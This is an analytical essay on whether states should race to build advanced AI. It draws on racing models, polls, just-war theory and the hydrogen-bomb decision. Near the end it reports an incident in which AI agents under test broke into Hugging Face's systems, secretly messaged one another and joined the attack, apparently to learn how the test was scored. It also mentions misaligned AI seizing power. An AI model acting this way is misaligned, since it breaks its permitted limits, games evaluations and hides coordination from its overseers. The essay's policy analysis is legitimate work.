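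The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this standard, because pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, drivers need licences and insurance, and most pedestrians also travel by car or bus. The AI race currently doesn't meet it for the girl in Azerbaijan, because she has no promised share of the gains, no rules protect her, and nobody who represents her has any influence over the speed of the race.

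Bostrom and colleagues think fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits in proportion to the risk. They propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments would consider compensating people for the chance of harm itself. Ordinary compensation comes after an accident, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. They add that governments should not apply the principle so strictly that it discourages useful experiments.

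Sharing the gains makes a small risk much easier to justify, but it does less to justify a large one. Leaving a million pounds on a sleeping man's pillow would not entitle anyone to play Russian roulette with him. A project with a one-in-six chance of killing everyone would need something much closer to actual consent, at least from governments that could speak for their people. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients who die before a delayed cure arrives, but failing to rescue someone sooner is usually less serious than endangering them.

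Other countries have occasionally forced powerful states to take notice of the risks those states impose on them. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. Within weeks of the explosion, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, though not underground.

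Future people can't protest or collect compensation. If AI caused human extinction, they would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong anyone. It is easier to see how they could be wronged if they were born under a dictatorship that AI had made permanent. As Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), such people might not have existed if their ancestors had chosen differently, but few would conclude that their ancestors had done nothing wrong.

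### What Americans want

The racing countries could at least ask their citizens. The best recent evidence of citizens' views comes from the United States, where 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control (also reported in Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China.

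CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, conducted on 16–18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. They can have both only if the United States can slow down and still stay ahead.

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. The Politico question is a better guide to how people would judge a race because it made them choose between goals, while people who rate goals one at a time can favor all of them.

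A survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. Even so, the result gives little support to a government that claims a mandate to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and none of these polls included people in Azerbaijan.

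### Could a race pass the tests for a just war?

Philosophers who write about war have thought hardest about when a state may endanger innocent people to defend itself. Their tests help judge the *extra* danger a state adds by racing, but they are too strict for AI development as a whole. Building something that can design medicines is not an attack, and a state doesn't need an enemy to justify it.

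A war needs a just cause, such as defence against an attack, and a rival's growing strength isn't one. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowed a state to strike first only if the enemy clearly intends to harm it, is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would make the enemy much more dangerous. Chinese data centres alone don't meet this standard, though AI-guided preparations to invade Taiwan might. A race to build advanced AI would have a just cause if it aimed to protect people from attack or coercion, but not if it aimed to secure dominance.

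A method is necessary only if no less dangerous one would achieve the same aim. If ChinaTalk is right that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, racing at full speed is unnecessary. A state can also reduce a rival's power to harm it by repairing software and protecting its own nuclear forces, and neither requires taking more risks with its most capable models.

War must also be a last resort, so a state must first seriously try the alternatives. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that, as he understood it, China had shown little interest when American officials tried to discuss AI safety. But in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The United States can hardly claim that talks have failed when they have only just begun.

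A war is proportionate only if the good it would do is worth the harm to everyone, including neutrals. Suppose racing adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills everybody. With 8.2 billion people alive, that amounts to 82 million deaths on average, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. About 3.4 million of them would be Americans, so an American government that counted only its own citizens would leave out about 96% of the harm. It might still believe that a Chinese victory would be worse, but to justify racing it would have to show a benefit large enough to outweigh all of those deaths.

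An AI race differs from a war in ways that should make a state more cautious. The worst dangers of most wars fall on the countries that fight them and their neighbours, whereas losing control of advanced AI could kill people everywhere, including the citizens the race was meant to protect. Wars also end, and people can then judge whether the fighting achieved its aim, but an AI race may never reach a point where people can make that judgment.

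Some advocates of racing may reply that the danger is too great for ordinary rules. Walzer called such a case a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. He thought a country might break even the rule against killing civilians, but only if it faced a defeat that was both imminent and catastrophic far beyond the ordinary horrors of war.

A permanent world dictatorship would be terrible enough to qualify as an emergency. But the United States is ahead of China in AI and has a secure nuclear deterrent, so defeat by China doesn't look imminent. An AI race also differs from Churchill's choice because the race itself could destroy the country it was supposed to save.

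Walzer thought Britain's bombing of German cities might have been defensible while Britain was fighting almost alone and had no other way to strike at Hitler. By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and that excuse was disappearing. Britain went on bombing cities for another three years, and most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after the emergency had passed.

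## How much danger does racing add?

Even if a rival's victory would be worse than its own, a state should race only if racing adds less danger than losing would. The danger racing adds is the risk of disaster if the state races minus the risk if it doesn't. This is smaller than the total risk of building advanced AI, because a developer with no rivals could still lose control of a system it did not understand.

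Nobody has measured how much danger racing adds. Researchers have instead built mathematical models of races. These can't measure the danger, but they show how competition could make developers less careful and what would strengthen or weaken that effect.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.

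The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins every team, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

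Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable both of them are. The leader would like to be completely safe, but if it is too careful, the follower can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The leader can therefore afford only as much safety as leaves the follower with no wish to overtake. A few steps of algebra give the limit:

1. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the follower has to make up the leader's lead in capability, so its own safety must be just below *s* − lead.
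2. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − lead to the follower, because that is its chance of success and it values success at 1.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − enmity), which is the leader's chance of success multiplied by what the follower thinks of it.
4. The follower wants to overtake if *s* − lead is greater than *s* × (1 − enmity). This simplifies to *s* being greater than lead ÷ enmity.

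The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of up to its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if that ratio is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could overtake by lowering its own safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2. But letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the enmity is 1, the same lead gives a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

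The enmity in this calculation is the follower's, since the follower decides whether to overtake. The model gives both teams the same enmity, but its algebra still implies that if the United States is ahead, it can take more precautions without being overtaken when China fears an American victory less. Talk of dominating China would then make American AI more dangerous, even if no American developer changed its opinion of China. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

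The model measures a lead as a fraction of the extra time that complete safety would take. If complete safety took 30 months of extra work, a six-month lead would be roughly 0.2. If it took a year, the same lead would be 0.5, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader could choose to be completely safe. How much safety a lead allows therefore depends on how long the safety work takes, which nobody knows for advanced AI.

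### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for more teams and for teams that know less about one another. The table gives the results for a case in which differences in capability can affect a team's speed as much as differences in precautions can.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
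|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The figures are chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. Adding teams raises the risk in every row, partly because the runner-up in a crowded race tends to be closer to the leader. The exception is when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

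Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because they can't tell whether they are weak enough to need a shortcut. When the enmity is 0.5, two such teams take every precaution, but if each learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises to 56%. If each also learns the other's capability, the chance falls to 42%, because a team that finds it is far ahead can relax. More information therefore does not always mean more danger, although the paper's summary suggests it does.

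This is a weak argument for secrecy between states. The United States and China already know a good deal about each other's AI, and each would need to know more to check whether the other was keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### What the model assumes

In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because precautions would only slow it down. All the danger therefore comes from competition, but this follows from the model's assumptions. The model can't be used to estimate how much of the real danger of AI comes from racing, and its 60% and 80% figures are not forecasts.

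The teams also know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds, while real developers don't. A developer that underestimates the risk will take too much of it even without a rival. Precautions don't always slow developers down, either. Training chatbots to follow instructions made them easier to control and more popular with customers, so competition can encourage some kinds of safety.

As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. That fits human extinction, but a state might expect a smaller disaster to harm mainly other people, and would then take fewer precautions than the model implies. The model leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

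Its most reliable result is that a short lead, a strong fear of the rival and large gains from skipping precautions all make a race more dangerous.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Other models reduce the decision to a choice between racing and holding back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of game, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with these payoffs, in which our state's comes first and the rival's second:

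| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, we get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, we get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So we race, the rival reasons the same way, and we each get 2, when we would each have got 3 if both had held back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, with payoffs more like these:

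| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **We race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival races, we still do better by racing. But if the rival holds back, we get 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. Each side wants to race only if it expects the other to, so both can safely hold back once each is confident enough that the other will.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets its best result by racing alone and winning, whereas in the trust dilemma it would prefer that nobody raced. A state moves from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma when it comes to believe that even an unopposed race would carry a high enough risk of losing control.

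The worse losing control would be, the smaller the chance of it needed to make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. Suppose the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma is the value of an unopposed victory in which the state keeps control, and losing control is worth 0. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint once the chance of losing control exceeds 25%. If losing control is worth −20, because it could kill everyone, the threshold falls to about 4%. The RAND model behaves similarly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reports that mutual restraint becomes stable in that model when the risk from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first.

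Both sides need to hold this belief. If American officials put the risk at 30% and Chinese officials put it at 1%, the Chinese are still in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. The Americans can work this out, so they will race as well. A government that takes the danger seriously therefore has a selfish reason to share its evidence with its rival.

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who expect a decisive advantage ought to fear losing control more than others do. To overwhelm every other military power, an AI system would probably have to improve so quickly that rivals had no time to catch up or intervene. Its developers would have just as little time to learn how to control it. And if the system could defeat the Chinese armed forces, it could presumably defeat the American ones too. This makes it hard to believe both that the system would give a state a decisive advantage and that the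 risk of losing control of it is tiny, though the argument doesn't show that the risk is high.

In a trust dilemma, two states can also avoid a race without much trust in each other. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that likelihood would have to be more than 50%. States need less trust in each other when they have more to lose from a race.

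Fear of a rival can still lead a careful state to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop it and sees a 10% chance of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if America doesn't, and considers that just as bad as losing control. A government that thinks only of national survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But it would stop if it could bring the chance of China developing superintelligence below 10%, so it would have good reason to look for a way to do that before building.

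### Running on thin ice

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, takes the doubt about racing further in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Time, 2023). She points out that a country that gets far enough ahead in an ordinary arms race wins, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI. She compares this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but somebody thinks of sprinting because another person might sprint first.

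If advanced AI causes a disaster, the state that raced to build it will suffer too. So racing can be a mistake even when a rival is already racing, because two racing states are more likely to cause a disaster than one. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, a state should always race if its rival does.

We can use Armstrong and colleagues' values to work out when Grace is right. Suppose there is a 30% chance of disaster if the rival races alone and a 50% chance if we join, and that joining gives us an even chance of finishing first. At an enmity of 0.4, holding back is worth 0.42 to us (0.7 × 0.6), and racing is worth 0.40. At an enmity of 0.5, racing is slightly better, at 0.375 against 0.35. So a government should stay out of this race if it would find its rival's victory bad but tolerable, and join if it fears that victory a little more. If joining added only a few percentage points to the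 risk, far more governments would have reason to join.

### The suicide region

Tan reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Businesses often delay a risky investment because they can learn from whoever goes first. Tan argues that a state racing to build AGI gets no such benefit from waiting, because a catastrophe caused by the leader's system would also harm the follower.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the first state that deploys it safely and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10, there is an 80% chance that it is safe, and each state would lose 500 in a catastrophe. A state that deploys first can expect to lose 30: it gains 80 on average from the prize, loses 100 on average from the catastrophe and spends 10 on deployment. A state that waits while its rival deploys can expect to lose 100, so if its rival would otherwise deploy, it does better to deploy first, even at an expected loss.

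If the loss from the catastrophe doubles to 1,000, a state loses 130 by deploying and 200 by waiting, so deploying is still better by 70. The catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad for both states, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of cases in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With the original loss of 500, this happens for any prize worth between 12.5 and 137.5. Doubling the loss raises the upper limit to 262.5, so states would deploy at an expected loss for a wider range of prizes.

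Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. More destructive weapons therefore make waiting more attractive.

The result depends heavily on what happens if a state waits. Tan assumes the rival deploys anyway, and that its system is no safer than the waiting state's would have been. If the rival would wait too, a state loses nothing by waiting, which is better than losing 30. If both states used the time to raise the chance of safety to 95%, the first to deploy could expect to gain 60. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, whereas the RAND researchers describe the choice before it starts. The model therefore gives governments more reason to prevent a race than to think one is unavoidable.

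A state that thinks itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to hurry. Suppose we believe our system has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has 70%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500, waiting has an expected loss of 150, and deploying is better by 120. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, deploying is better by 170. So the people who fear AI most can have the strongest reason to rush, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If each of them believes they are the most careful, at least two are wrong.

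Tan concludes that states need to change what they stand to win or lose. If the loser received half the prize, for example, neither side would have any reason to hurry. Private penalties would also help, because they fall only on the state or company that deploys, while a catastrophe would harm others too. Under Tan's formula, the developer would have to put up twice a single state's loss from the catastrophe. Tan admits this is impossible for global ruin, but smaller penalties would still discourage some reckless deployments.

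### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant many of the claims made by racing's supporters, including that AGI might let its owner dominate everyone else. They still argue that racing would be against a state's own interests.

AI could kill at least 100 million people, or do comparable harm, in several ways. Misaligned AI could seize power. People who controlled aligned AI could use it to dominate others, and a state that feared being dominated could start a war to prevent it. A series of disruptions could overwhelm society, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems because anyone who refused would fall behind. Technical alignment work directly addresses only the first of these dangers. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to create however capable the AI is.

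Racing weakens technical safety research as well. Much of this research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and the results are useful only if developers can stop when a test shows that it is. A state determined to finish first has largely given up the ability to stop. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

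A good reply is that safety researchers need capable models to study, and may soon use them to do much of the research. Slowing AI would then slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this, but rightly argue that it doesn't justify racing by itself. The benefit of faster progress depends on whether researchers run out of things to learn from current models before new ones arrive. If they are still finding serious problems in a model when its successor replaces it, they need time more than a better model.

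Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the prisoner's dilemma to reflect their arguments. They lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters think. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But if the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. With these payoffs, a cautious government would still race, since it could never do worse by racing and might do better.

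Their case therefore rests on two further claims, that a state can make its rival less likely to race by holding back, and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They reasonably think no government can be certain of this, but a government that put the chance at 95% would still want an answer.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add more about war. A racing state risks being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI, and they think analysts of international relations have neglected the last of these. (Two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers' agreement is not independent evidence.)

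A race could lead to war partly because governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A government with less time to make decisions might also be tempted to let machines control its nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack just to stop a rival's AI project, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

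Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a state that wants to win the race without a war. Its rival will keep up if spies can steal the state's work, but if they can't, the rival may decide that only an attack will stop the project. The state could avoid this dilemma if its rival didn't understand what AI could do, but then the state would have had little reason to race.

Aschenbrenner gives the best defense of racing. He argues that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up some of its advantage to work on safety at the most dangerous stage, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports him up to a point, because a longer lead allows more safety.

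But racing can raise the rival's enmity. Suppose a crash programme increases the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3, and China's fear of an American victory increases the enmity from 0.5 to 0.9. The level of safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.4 to 0.33. If China also speeds up, the lead may not grow at all. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China doesn't attack first, if the lead doesn't create a dictator at home, and if the American government wants to use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants this.

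Officials may also accept too much risk because defeat seems unbearable. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to the enemy was worse than nuclear war. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that is an enmity above 1, and the risk of disaster will do little to deter people who feel it.

### Evidence from laboratories and rockets

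Some AI companies have weakened their safety commitments under competition. In 2023, OpenAI created a team to work out how to control superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke this promise, and the company disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

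Anthropic's case fits the racing models more closely. In February 2026 it removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this condition almost exactly, since a team in it can be only as careful as its lead allows. The change is good evidence that competition weakens promises, but weaker evidence that competition made Anthropic's AI systems more dangerous, because the new policy also committed the company to publishing reports on their risks.

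There is also evidence on the other side. The leading American developers voluntarily paused some of their work later in 2026, with no guarantee that their rivals would do the same.

One reason for the pauses was that in July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, 2026). The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of systems well short of superintelligence, but it doesn't show that racing was the cause.

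Tan predicts that a limited disaster of this kind would not slow the race unless it changed what the racers stood to gain or lose. The pauses are some evidence against this, though they were short and covered only part of the companies' work.

Most of this evidence concerns companies that compete for customers and investors, often with others in the same country. The American government could relieve much of this competitive pressure by requiring the same precautions of every American developer, without any agreement with China. So if competition does make AI more dangerous, one government could reduce some of that danger on its own.

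The space race is an older example of competition between states. In January 1967 a fire killed three American astronauts in their capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Gene Kranz, a flight director, told his staff that they had been too keen to keep to the schedule. Three months later the Soviet Union launched a cosmonaut in Soyuz 1, although the spacecraft's unmanned tests had gone badly, and he died when its parachute failed. Both countries then paused crewed launches until October 1968, and the Americans still landed on the Moon the following summer.

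This fits Tan's theory better than it seems to, because each accident hurt only the careless country and so gave it a reason to slow down. If a catastrophe had struck both countries equally, neither would have gained by letting the other go first.

### Estimating what racing adds

People who argue about racing often give one figure for the danger of AI when they need two, one with a race and one without. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe if states race, and a 15% chance if they don't. Racing then adds five percentage points. A critic may still blame racing for the whole 20%, and a supporter may blame it for none, on the grounds that the danger exists anyway because China is building AI too.

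A government could make a rough estimate by asking which precautions its developers would drop in a race, and what share of dangerous faults those precautions would have caught. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has a fault that could lead to a catastrophe. If a careful programme would catch 80% of such faults, the remaining risk is 4%. If a rushed programme would catch only 60%, the risk is 8%, so racing adds four percentage points. But if the chance of a dangerous fault is only 1%, the same drop from 80% to 60% adds just 0.2 points. Two officials who agree on how much racing weakens safety work can therefore still disagree about whether to race, because they have different views of how hard advanced AI is to control.

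People who haven't made this comparison usually can't name any precaution that a race would remove, and they may give the same risk estimate for a crash programme as for a careful one.

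## What does waiting cost?

If a state decides racing is too dangerous and waits, a rival might gain power over it, and people might die whom earlier AI could have saved. The size of these harms depends on which policy the state chooses, because people use "waiting" to mean three different ones.

### Three policies called waiting

A state might choose never to build advanced AI, whatever its rivals do. It would then need some other protection against a rival that did build it, much as a country without a navy might rely on an ally's.

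A state might instead build only once a rival does. To do this, it needs a way to detect the rival's project, a reserve of skilled people and equipment, and enough time to catch up. The time it takes to notice and then build must be shorter than the time the rival needs to turn a working system into a serious threat. Suppose a state would notice after six months and then need two years to build. It could catch up in time if the rival needed three years, but not if the rival needed one.

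Finally, a state might keep building but choose to stay close behind the leader. It needs to see enough of the leader's work to learn from it, and it needs enough chips and engineers to copy it. Following doesn't protect a state from the leader's accidents, which is why waiting has no value in Tan's model of a race.

People who disagree about waiting often have different policies in mind. Critics who say that waiting would leave the United States defenceless usually take it to mean not building advanced AI at all, while people who point to the success of Chinese companies take it to mean building after others have done so first.

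### The hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1949 a few American scientists and officials argued in secret about whether to build a hydrogen bomb or wait. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August, and American aircraft had detected radioactive traces of it within days. Some of the officials wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". It would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen atoms, and might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, called for a "quantum jump" to stay ahead.

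The commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, though its members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. They still favored other work on nuclear weapons, recommending atomic weapons for the battlefield and supporting research on "boosters", which use a little fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

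In a majority annex, six of the eight members present argued that nobody should ever produce the Super, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that American work on the Super would not deter it. If the Soviets used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super.

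The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wrote a minority annex. They wanted the president to declare that it was wrong to begin developing a hydrogen bomb, and to invite other countries to pledge not to. If a country broke the pledge, they expected the United States to detect its test. This was close to a policy of building only once a rival did. It was unusually practical for the hydrogen bomb because the committee thought nobody could be sure one worked without exploding it. A country that cheated would therefore have had to carry out a detectable test before it had a weapon it could trust.

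President Truman never considered the minority's proposal. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described the decision in The New York Review of Books. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. By one account he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when everyone nodded, he said, "we have no choice". Bundy thinks Truman was right to prefer building the bomb to renouncing it unconditionally. But he regrets that nobody proposed to the president a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which each country could have checked from outside the other's territory.

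In public, Truman said only that he had directed the commission to "continue its work" on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

The Soviet Union would probably have gone ahead with a hydrogen bomb whatever Truman decided. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that a team of Soviet physicists had been studying hydrogen bombs since 1946. A second group, including Andrei Sakharov, joined the work in June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Still, the American decision may have hurried them. Goncharov writes that within four days of Truman's announcement, the committee in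 charge of the Soviet programme discussed how to speed up work on its hydrogen bomb.

The main tests went as follows. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

| Date | Country | Test | Approximate yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1949 | Soviet Union | RDS-1 | 20 kilotons | Atomic bomb |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | Hydrogen bomb, far too heavy for an aircraft |
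| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large atomic bomb |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | RDS-6s | 400 kilotons | Atomic bomb with some fusion fuel |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb suitable for aircraft |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft |

### What waiting would have cost Truman

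Strauss believed that if Truman had waited, the Soviet Union would have had the United States at its mercy. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which designed American hydrogen bombs, came to disagree. He explained why in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and in his book *The Advisors* (1976).

York imagined that the United States gave up the hydrogen bomb but kept improving its atomic bombs, and that the Soviet Union did not follow its example. In what he called the worst plausible case, the Soviet programme goes exactly as it did in reality. The Soviet test of August 1953 does not put the Soviets ahead, because the United States already has King, a slightly more powerful atomic bomb, but it alarms the Americans into a crash programme. The actual American programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test, so at the same pace the Americans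 would have tested a hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1956. York thought they would have gone faster, because computers had improved and theorists would have kept working on the problem, and he put the test between September 1955 and April 1956.

The Soviet Union tested its hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so even in this case the United States would have been between two months ahead and five months behind. York concluded that a few months would not have mattered, because a country usually needs several years to go from one successful test to a useful number of weapons, and the United States had more factories for making them.

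York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because without the Mike test they would not have known that a much better design existed. Goncharov's account partly supports him. When Soviet physicists heard about Bravo in March 1954, they realised that the Americans had found an effective design, and within weeks they had worked out the crucial idea of using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress separate fusion fuel. But that January they had already sketched a two-part bomb in which gas did the compressing, so they might have reached that idea fairly soon without Bravo.

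York also assumed that the Americans would have had their own crucial idea in time. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had it in early 1951, during the last calculations for a fusion experiment that the United States had planned in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Without that experiment, the idea might have come much later. Buying computers and hiring physicists for a crash programme doesn't guarantee an insight by a particular year.

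York knew how the Soviet programme had turned out, which Truman could not have known in January 1950. American intelligence had just been wrong by nearly four years about the Soviet atomic bomb, so a cautious president had good reason to distrust any forecast. Waiting was therefore a gamble at the time, even though it might have done little harm in the end.

Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks any president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb would have suffered terrible political damage when the Soviet Union appeared to have a breakthrough. A government that waits therefore needs voters who will stay calm when a rival seems to be ahead, even if its scientists are confident they can catch up.

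These objections make York's dates doubtful, but they weaken his conclusion less, because it depends mainly on America's other weapons. In 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 200. The Soviet Union's experience also supports York, because it did come second. For three years after Mike it had nothing comparable, but its atomic bombs and large army were enough to protect it. It lost no territory, and in June 1953 it put down an uprising in East Germany without American interference.

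### Biological weapons

The United States stopped developing biological weapons first, and its rival cheated. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on other countries doing the same.

Nixon's advisers thought the country would lose little by giving up biological weapons. Germs take days to work and can blow back on the army that releases them, and American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. American research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

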